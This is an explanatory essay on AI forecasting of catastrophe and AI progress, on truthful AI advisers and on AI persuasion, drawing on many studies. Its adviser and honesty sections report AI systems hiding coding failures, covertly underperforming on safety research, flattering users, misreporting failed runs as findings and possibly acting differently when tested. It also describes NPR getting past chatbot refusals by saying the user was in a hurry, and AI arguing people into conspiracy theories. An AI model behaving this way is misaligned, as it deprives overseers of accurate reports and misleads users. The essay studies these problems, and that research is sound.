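Officials will often read an AI's forecast and then form their own judgement. Whether the forecast makes them more accurate seems to depend on what they already know. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), groups predicted sports results with and without AI agents in the discussion. The agents improved accuracy overall, but apparently only on questions the participants understood, such as which team would win. The groups did worse than the betting odds implied they should when predicting whether the total score would go over or under a set number, a question on which people were largely guessing. The participants still liked the agents, and 89% thought business teams would want them.

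*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) also found that people's own abilities predicted the success of their AI-assisted forecasts better than the model's test results did. The pilot scored these forecasts against a market where traders bet real money. Its groups were small, and it was meant to prepare for a larger trial.

AI advice may be worse for groups than for individuals. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but damaged the wisdom of crowds. A likely reason is that people who consult the same system start making the same mistakes. Suppose ten analysts each have a typical error of 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the error of their average is about 6 points. If an AI adviser cuts each analyst's error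 to 15 points but gives their errors a correlation of 0.8, the error of the average rises to almost 14 points, and a ministry that relies on that average is worse informed. Analysts could avoid this by writing down their own estimates before they look at the AI's.

More accurate forecasts also don't guarantee better results. The same review describes a bakery where AI support improved sales forecasts and reduced waste, but total sales fell.

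### Experts and superforecasters on the risk of catastrophe

These contests don't test whether anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 10% while another says 1%. There is a 35% chance that it won't happen in ten years, and the forecaster who was wrong will then have the better Brier score. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) called forecasting tournaments misaligned with the goal of useful forecasts in this area, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

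The Forecasting Research Institute tried to address this problem with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and answered many shorter-range questions. The institute paid them for accuracy and for persuading others, hoping that argument would partly replace the feedback forecasters normally get.

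The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe was defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. The definitions of catastrophe and extinction count deaths, so they leave out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI.

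In four months of discussion, neither side materially moved the other's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. That is discouraging for anyone who expects well-informed people to converge once they share their reasons. Harford notes that forecasting tournaments have reduced political polarisation elsewhere, but participants in those tournaments were answering questions that would soon be settled.

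Some of the failure may have come from the format. Participants argued in written comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement takes extinction risk very seriously.

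But a better format might not have been enough. The people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-range indicators. They expected similar events over the next few years but disagreed about where those events would lead, so little in the near future could prove either side wrong.

### How well both groups predicted AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines four tests of AI ability, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across all four tests, the superforecasters had given the actual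 outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

The rest of the data doesn't support the conclusion that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts did worse on green technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have expected technology to advance faster in general, which would have made their forecasts better on AI but worse on green technology. Individuals' short-range accuracy did not correlate with their beliefs about long-range risk. The typical participant was less accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

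Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared predictions for that year with the results. The median forecast was almost exactly right on a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against 40.7%) but 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Large misses have continued, and nearly all are in the same direction, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, that year.

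The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports that both groups raised their estimates of AI's impact over nine months, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. The panel also forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100 and, if so, expected this in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. Superforecasters were once much more sceptical about AI progress than experts, but now expect it slightly sooner. The earlier and current panels differ, as do the questions they answered, but events seem to have changed superforecasters' views more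 than four months of argument did.

The 2050 figure assumes that the milestone arrives this century, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median expert's forecasts imply even odds of arrival only by the late 2050s. If the milestone does arrive this century, the median expert sees a one in four chance that it comes by 2039, in which case a government that planned for 2050 would be unprepared. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

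### "If the release is delayed, what follows?"

The head of a laboratory usually needs a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, as if they hadn't fully grasped the concept. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best humans.

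Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 40% chance of causing a serious incident if the company releases it on time and 20% if the company delays. Safe models never cause incidents. The company's tests are decent, so it delays 80% of the dangerous models and only 10% of the safe ones. Two-thirds of the delayed models are then dangerous, compared with about one in 19 of the others. The correct forecasts are:

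- if the release is delayed, a 13% chance of an incident
- if it is not delayed, a 2% chance

In this example a delay halves the risk of an incident, but a hurried reader of the forecasts would conclude that delays cause incidents. The forecasts are accurate, but they reflect which kinds of models get delayed as well as the effect of the delay itself.

One remedy is to add the missing facts to the condition, in this case by asking about delayed and undelayed models with the same test results. Ten such yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations. Alexander points out that working through them all would be an absurd amount of work for people, but that someone using AI would only have to pay more. Checking the answers is harder, because the company can't both delay a release and not delay it. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game about building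 civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Success in Freeciv would show that an AI system can tell causes from coincidences, though an AI laboratory's rivals are less predictable than those in the game.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. An example on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, is about rhinovirus, a common cause of colds. Whether infections fall by half may depend on people using nasal sprays and ventilating buildings better. If a trusted forecaster announces that infections will fall, people may not take these steps, and then infections don't fall.

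Suppose the fall has an 80% chance of happening if people hear that it is impossible and a 20% chance if they hear that it is certain, with the chance declining linearly as the published forecast rises. If a forecaster publishes 80%, the true chance becomes 32%. Only a forecast of 50% is still correct after everyone has read it.

Warnings about AI are hard to score. If a forecast of disaster persuades a company to fix its model, the disaster doesn't happen and the forecast looks like a false alarm. The forecaster can partly avoid this by stating the condition ("if the company releases the model unchanged"), but if the company then fixes the model, the condition is never met and nobody can score the forecast. A forecaster who is paid or promoted for accuracy therefore has little reason to give the warnings that are most effective at preventing disasters.

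### Taleb's objection

Woodside and Hendrycks cite Taleb's warning that forecasts create a false sense of security. He argues that people who trust a forecast feel able to do without the reserves they would keep if they knew the future was unpredictable. An event that the forecaster missed or thought too unlikely to matter can then ruin them. Taleb would rather build systems that can survive surprises than try to predict them.

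Even an accurate forecast can lead to a less safe decision. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a new model a 0.5% chance of having a catastrophic flaw. Full testing would catch 90% of such flaws, leaving a risk of 0.05%. If the low forecast reassures the company and it runs a shorter set of tests that catches only 30%, the remaining risk is 0.35%, seven times as high. That might be a sensible saving for an ordinary fault, but nobody could recover from this one.

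The usual reply is that forecasts don't have to be falsely reassuring, because a forecaster can state the probability of the worst outcomes separately and give a wide range where the evidence is thin. The persuasion tournament asked directly about extinction, and the timelines survey gave wide ranges. A minister who hears "probably harmless, with a 1% chance of losing control permanently" has no excuse for ignoring that risk.

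This answers Taleb only in part, because forecasters' estimates of tail risks are their least reliable. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction as odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but nobody had tested them when the institute published the result. The difference between a risk of 1% and one in 10,000 could decide whether a company releases a model, and no track record can yet show which estimate is closer to the truth. Using a high risk forecast to justify extra testing is therefore safer than using a low one to justify less.

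## Truthful AI advisers

A forecast gives a decision-maker a probability, but somebody still has to choose the question, weigh the evidence and decide what to do. An AI adviser, meaning a system that answers questions in conversation and recommends actions, can help with all three tasks. Its advice is harder to score than a forecast, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the decision-maker had done something else.

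### One request, from question to recommendation

Suppose the head of a laboratory is deciding whether a new model should run training experiments without a person approving each one, and asks an AI adviser, "How can we drop the approval step without losing time?" An adviser that takes the question literally will accept its premise that dropping the step is a good idea and plan the change without examining it. A better adviser would also point out that nobody has yet shown the step to be unnecessary.

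The adviser then gathers evidence. It has a clear advantage over a human aide because it can read every log instead of a summary. For example, it might find that the model got around a restriction in four of 2,000 test runs, which the summary left out. But it may miss reports it has no permission to open, rely on an outdated version of a document, or pick up text planted by someone with an interest in the outcome.

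Next, the adviser has to judge what those four runs mean. They might be harmless accidents, or signs of a habit that the model suppresses when it recognises a test. The adviser has few past cases to learn from, so it can easily be wrong while sounding sure. It may also be biased, because the company that trained it discouraged it from raising alarms about AI, or because it is a copy of the model under review and shares the fault it is looking for.

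The recommendation also depends on values, such as how much delay the head should accept to avoid a small chance of disaster. An adviser can hide that choice in a factual-sounding phrase like "the risk is acceptable". The head may also push back ("the team has worked on this for months"), and the adviser may soften its conclusion to please the head. If the adviser holds firm, and the head keeps human approval for experiments that touch the monitoring software but drops it for the rest, the advice has led to a safer decision with little delay.

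*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that trustworthy systems of this kind need demonstrable competence, good intellectual habits and falsifiability, meaning that people can test what the system tells them. Falsifiability may be the most useful to the laboratory head, who can't easily assess the adviser's general competence but can open the four logs.

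### Truthfulness, honesty and negligence

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes, or internally represents as true. An adviser that believes and repeats an outdated report is honest but not truthful. An adviser that believes the four runs are a serious warning but writes "no significant incidents" is dishonest, even if the runs later turn out to have been harmless.

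Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the target. An evaluator can check truthfulness by comparing a statement with the world, without having to settle what it means for software to believe something. Rewarding honesty can also backfire. If a system gains from making a false statement but must pass an honesty check, it has an incentive to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". For example, if a developer wants to hear that its models are safe, its AI adviser could come to believe this wrongly and still pass a perfect lie detector test.

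Because no system can be right every time, "Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) proposes a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard rises as the technology improves, so a mistake that was excusable one year could be negligent a few years later. It doesn't require proof of harm, because harm is hard to trace and victims of deception often don't notice it. Certification bodies would assess whether a system is reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies would rule on individual statements when somebody challenged them. Companies could set up these bodies, or a legislature could require them.

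Evans and colleagues give several reasons for holding AI to a stricter standard of truthfulness than people. Legal penalties for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for software. One system can also tell personalised lies to millions of people. Finally, machines are cheaper to monitor than people, and restricting what they say is less objectionable.

The main danger is that whoever controls the adjudicators controls what AI may say. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could use the adjudicators for censorship and propaganda, or that an idea of the truth could become so fixed that people can't correct it. They would therefore limit the rules to egregious untruths, let AI systems propose unconventional theories, and avoid tying adjudicators closely to precedent.

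These precautions are especially important for statements about AI itself. If someone had confidently predicted in 2022 that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, an adjudicator who relied on superforecasters might have classed the prediction as a negligent falsehood, even though it turned out to be correct.

A standard that prohibits only false statements permits misleading true ones. "The model respected every restriction in 1,996 of 2,000 runs" is accurate, but it could reassure a laboratory head who ought to be worried about the other four runs.

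### How chatbots answered questions about voting

Election rules are a convenient test of truthfulness because there is an official answer to compare with. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents a study of seven AI products before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the study. The researchers asked the products common questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races.

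In a sample from October, 13.9% of AI products' answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. On voting questions, one in three answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from OpenAI's ChatGPT. The products failed to answer 32% of questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English.

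The American broadcaster NPR reported the study in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and also ran a smaller test. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. NPR got past most of the refusals by telling the chatbots that the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, four of the five gave lists of candidates to a supposed liberal voter and a supposed conservative voter.

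Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the nonprofit did part of its research through an API, the interface software developers use. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API answers with those on the website and found them similar. If so, missing safeguards don't explain an error rate of one in three, though nobody outside the nonprofit has published that comparison. Anthropic also said it had updated Claude's default instructions, and that requests for voting recommendations made up about 0.01% of American conversations in one week of September. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

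Other tests found similar or worse problems. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated, a broader category than wrong. The Dutch data protection authority asked chatbots to match voters with parties. One of the same two parties came first in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot (University of Amsterdam, 2025). Some parties hardly appeared even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. Checking only for false statements could miss this kind of bias.

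Chatbots can be wrong, but so can the other sources voters would use instead. A study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that about one in eight voters turned to chatbots around the 2024 general election. People who used them to look up political issues gained roughly as much knowledge as people who used a search engine.

A laboratory head can take only limited reassurance from that result. A negligence standard could catch a chatbot's error about a registration deadline because the correct date is published. Nobody has published the correct interpretation of four suspicious test runs, so evaluators can't calculate an error rate for questions like that.

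### Measuring honesty and sycophancy

To test a model's honesty, researchers need evidence of what it represents as true. One method is to ask it a question neutrally, then ask again in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as when the model is playing a company's spokesperson. If the second answer contradicts the first, they count it as a lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used this method in *The MASK Benchmark* and found that larger models had more factual knowledge but were not more honest.

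When an AI system carries out a long task, evaluators can compare its own report with the record of what it did. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in the company's own tests. Owen notes that the headline gives no point of comparison. Without the underlying rate, the doubling could be from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, or from one in ten to one in five.

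OpenAI also reported in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. A laboratory that asks such a model for advice about AI risk therefore can't assume it is getting the model's best effort, even if the model is excellent at other work.

Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to tell users what they want to hear, is easy to provoke. A researcher asks a question with a known answer, disputes whatever the model replies, and counts how often it changes its answer. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots that are now old in this way, using mathematical and medical questions. They changed their answers in 58.2% of cases, to a correct answer in 43.5% and to a wrong one in 14.7%. Even the changes to a correct answer are not clearly improvements, because an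 adviser that yields to any objection helps only people whose objections are right.

A sycophantic adviser's approval is also less informative. Suppose one plan in five is dangerous. A frank adviser approves 90% of safe plans and 20% of dangerous ones, so its approval lowers the chance that a plan is dangerous from 20% to about 5%. A sycophantic adviser, influenced by signs that the head likes a plan, approves 97% of safe plans and 70% of dangerous ones. Its approval lowers the chance only to about 15%, though the head may feel just as reassured. The head could avoid some of the sycophancy by asking for an assessment before revealing a preference, or by presenting the plan as a competitor's.

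### Would advisers warn against an intelligence explosion?

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber argues that good AI advisers could help humanity avoid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems and progress accelerates beyond anyone's control. Goldhaber sets three conditions: people turn to AI advisers and trust them, the advisers reason reliably enough to deserve that trust, and they share enough common ground for different advisers and their users to trust one another's reasoning. If these hold and an intelligence explosion really is dangerous, the advisers would recommend avoiding it, and humanity could coordinate around the advice.

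Goldhaber imagines two ways this could happen. Members of the public might each learn from their own adviser that they stand to lose from an intelligence explosion, and realise that everyone else is hearing the same thing. Or rival governments might receive the same good strategic advice, understand that the race endangers them all, and learn how to verify an agreement to stop.

When governments are racing to develop AI, shared knowledge of the danger matters more than any individual warning. A government that fears the danger may still race if it thinks its rival doesn't fear it, but it has less reason to if it knows the rival's advisers have reached the same conclusion. Shared knowledge wouldn't stop a leader who expects to win the race and control the result.

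Goldhaber insists that nobody should build advisers to promote a particular policy. If a developer chose an adviser's conclusion in advance, people who disagreed with that conclusion would have no reason to trust the adviser, and it could no longer help rivals agree.

In 2026 Goldhaber returned to the argument and named three ways it could fail. One is that developers have an incentive to train away any concerns their systems express about AI development. Another is that advisers may be sycophantic, when they should act more like doctors, who serve a patient's health even when the news is unwelcome.

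The remaining failure is fragmentation, in which groups listen to different advisers, and some hold back while others race ahead. Goldhaber compares the hopeful case to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only by cooperating, so each is glad to cooperate as long as the others do. Fragmentation could turn this into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, no matter what the others do. For example, a company advised that the danger is small will see a cautious rival mainly as an opportunity.

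Goldhaber suggests testing advisers for good habits of reasoning and giving them a shared body of knowledge. Such tests would protect best against pressure from developers if an outside organization ran them. That organization could give advisers from several companies the same evidence about a model, sometimes changing the maker's name, and see whether any adviser was more lenient when its own developer was named.

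### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, accepts part of this picture. Dai has argued that AI systems with enough strategic competence might recognise rapid self-improvement as too dangerous and help people to pause it, but that AI may not become good at strategy soon enough. Like Finnveden, Dai expects AI to improve fastest where feedback is quick. Dai adds that present systems need far more examples than people do to learn a skill, so they rely on huge amounts of practice, which philosophy and long-range strategy don't allow.

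Dai counts flattery and plausible-sounding argument among the skills that AIs learn quickly from feedback, since users show at once whether an answer pleased them. If that is right, AI advisers will by default seem wiser than they are. Dai reports being unable to get a trustworthy opinion from an AI on whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field are reasonable, and sees almost no improvement in this.

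Forecasting takes judgement, but thousands of forecasting questions have known answers, and developers can refine AI forecasters on them. The forecasters' success therefore does not necessarily contradict Dai. A better test would be a judgement that experts make without an answer key. In one such study, models choose between proposals for AI safety research.

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an AI model wrote proposals and experienced safety researchers scored them from one to five. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals that a researcher had judged, with strong confidence, to be at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time,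 compared with 50% for guessing.

A score of 60% means about 55 correct choices out of 92. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten people tossing coins would is about one in three. Luck could explain almost all the models' scores. Sarah Wang's rerun in November 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, showed no sign of progress, with two newer models scoring near chance and one below it.

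These results support Dai, but less strongly than the scores suggest. The answer key consists of other people's opinions, so a model that disagrees with it might be right. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each answered it. One reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had no web search and little room to reason.

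The researchers' disagreements may be the better evidence for Dai's view. Before discussion, they agreed with one another on only 53% of choices. If experts can barely agree on which safety project is better, developers have little reliable feedback for training a model. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test, built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals and the ratings that conference reviewers gave them. Its margin of error is about three percentage points, compared with ten for the 92 pairs, though its labels are also opinions.

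Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two leading models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that needed judgement.

One mistake from that round would be particularly serious in an adviser. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to reply, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then mistook these failures for evidence about the models' abilities and presented them as a key finding. A laboratory head who received that analysis would have been misled about the models.

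Epoch tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem in an adviser that needs to know when to defer.

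The two leading models, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie at the top of an index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, but Fable averaged 82% on Epoch's work and Astra 65%. OpenAI's previous model had also scored 65% in October. If the two rounds are comparable, Astra improved on benchmarks but not at the job, as Dai would predict. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar verdict after using Astra, writing in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that it has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom".

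However, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points between the same two rounds, which is hard to reconcile with Dai's impression that judgement is hardly improving. The better-defined tasks may explain part of the gain. For now, a laboratory head has good reason to use an AI adviser to find the four important logs among 2,000, but much less reason to accept its interpretation of them.

### Could better advisers speed up AI?

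Dai also asks whether anyone can improve AI reasoning where data are scarce without making AI more capable in general. One obvious way to improve it would be to build systems that learn from a few examples, as people do. But such systems would learn everything else faster too, and they might arrive before researchers know how to align them.

The research judgement that helps with safety is hard to separate from the judgement that helps make models stronger. A model that could pick the best of ten safety experiments could probably also pick the best of ten experiments for making models stronger. An adviser good enough to warn of an intelligence explosion might also help to start one, because companies trying to automate AI research need the same skill. Ho and colleagues built their test of research judgement because automated research agents need to recognise a bad idea before using computing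 power on it.

Goldhaber thinks judgement can outpace general capability, but not by default. Developers could invest heavily in collecting feedback on reasoning that is hard to verify, or they could build systems in which one existing model drafts an analysis, another checks its sources and a third argues the opposite case. Goldhaber sees less risk in the second approach because it leaves the models unchanged. That is an advantage, but a company could use a similar system to carry out research into stronger models.

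Finnveden's reply that developers can probably reach dangerous models without better reasoning tools also applies to advisers. Companies will also presumably improve their models' judgement whatever outsiders do. Both points make outside work on AI judgement look less dangerous, but if companies will do this work anyway, outsiders who also do it add little benefit.

The best projects for outsiders are therefore ones that companies would neglect and that do little to make models more capable. Independent tests for bias about AI risk are one example, because no company gains much from learning that its AI adviser is too lenient towards the company's own products. Truthfulness standards and tools for tracing a claim to its source also qualify.

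Benchmarks of judgement are less clearly safe. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train their models to do well on a particular benchmark, so developers could use a good benchmark of research judgement to train models that have it. Baig and colleagues limit that risk by sharing their 92 pairs with safety researchers who apply for access, which lets others check the results. Nobody could restrict a general method for learning from few examples this way once competitors understood it. The method would improve advisers at the same time as it made the systems they are meant to assess more capable.

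## AI persuasion and defences against manipulation

Anyone who controls an AI adviser can have it argue for a conclusion they chose in advance. Persuasion of this kind becomes manipulation when it changes what people believe or do by bypassing or misleading their reasoning. It could reach decisions about AI by three routes:

- A company or a state uses AI to shift public opinion, which changes the laws that legislators are willing to pass.
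- Someone uses AI to deceive a decision-maker directly, such as a minister or the head of a laboratory.
- An AI system misleads the people who oversee it, for example so that they approve its release.

Researchers know most about how AI persuasion affects the public, because members of the public are easy to recruit for online experiments. The evidence about ministers and overseers is mostly indirect.

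### How far one conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

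Lin and colleagues tested opinions about candidates, which are harder to shift. Their American participants exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The AI was more persuasive when it discussed policy instead of personality, and it mainly shifted the opinions of people who had opposed its candidate.

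*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied people who already believed a conspiracy theory. GPT-4 Turbo answered each person's own version of the theory with evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had AI systems compete against human persuaders, including world champion debaters and professional canvassers who could earn prizes of up to £1,000.

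| Experiment | Sample | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political issues (*Levers*) | More than 91,000 conversations | 9.4 points in the average condition | 36–42% of it after a month, for GPT-4o |
| US presidential candidates (Lin and colleagues) | More than 2,300 people | 2–3 points | About a third of it after a month |
| Conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | 2,190 believers | Belief fell by about 20% | Still present after two months |
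| AI against human experts | 2,782 people who returned for the follow-up | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for people | 1.9 points for AI after 5–10 months, none detectable for people |

These effects are large for political campaigning. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But these effects are measured on an opinion scale, and a shift in opinion may not change a vote. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 will still vote for the opponent.

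The finding that conversations with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs has held up in several later experiments. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect persists when people think they are talking to a human. However, the original study's public data record, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs* (2024), gained correction files in September 2026 and now lists 2,044 believers in the main analyses.

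Conspiracy theories that are still forming are a harder test of AI persuasion. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), conversations of about seven minutes with a language model reduced suspicions of a cover-up after recent events, including the assassination of Charlie Kirk. But the conversations did not clearly make people more careful about later theories. A month later, those who had discussed the assassination were no less inclined than others to see a conspiracy behind a new mass shooting.

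Changing an opinion is different from getting someone to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked with an AI that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, which meant entering their name and email address on a separate website. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign about AI regulation could therefore get many people to write to a legislator without changing what the public thinks.

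### Volume of information and its cost in accuracy

In the *Levers* experiments, giving the AI information about the user added only 0.43 points to its persuasive effect on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person's psychology. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

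The most effective instruction was to provide many facts and evidence. It raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 for a model that was simply told to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values did less. The contest with human experts also suggests that the amount of information matters. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over them disappeared.

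*Just the Facts* (2026) shows that information matters for conspiracy beliefs too. The experiment compared eight versions of the debunking conversation. The AI still reduced belief when its replies were shorter, when its aim to persuade was stated openly, and when it sent a single message instead of holding a dialogue. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts and arguments.

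When an AI made more claims, a smaller share of them was usually accurate. Telling the newer GPT-4o to provide facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The average conversation had 5.6 checkable claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI built for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. Such an AI would make between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

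False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but persuaded people no better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the *Levers* and voter studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that needs 22 arguments for one side of an issue may run out of good ones and start using bad ones. It also isn't penalised for bad arguments during the conversation. In the contest with human experts, the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

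### When the same model argues both sides

If people can recognise better evidence, a model should be more persuasive when it argues for the truth. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of AI persuasion, suggested testing this by having AI argue for and against the same claim. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model that argued for or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false.

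| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, true conclusions had no reliable advantage over false ones. Chance could explain the differences in the first two rows, and Claude was better at spreading the theories than at debunking them.

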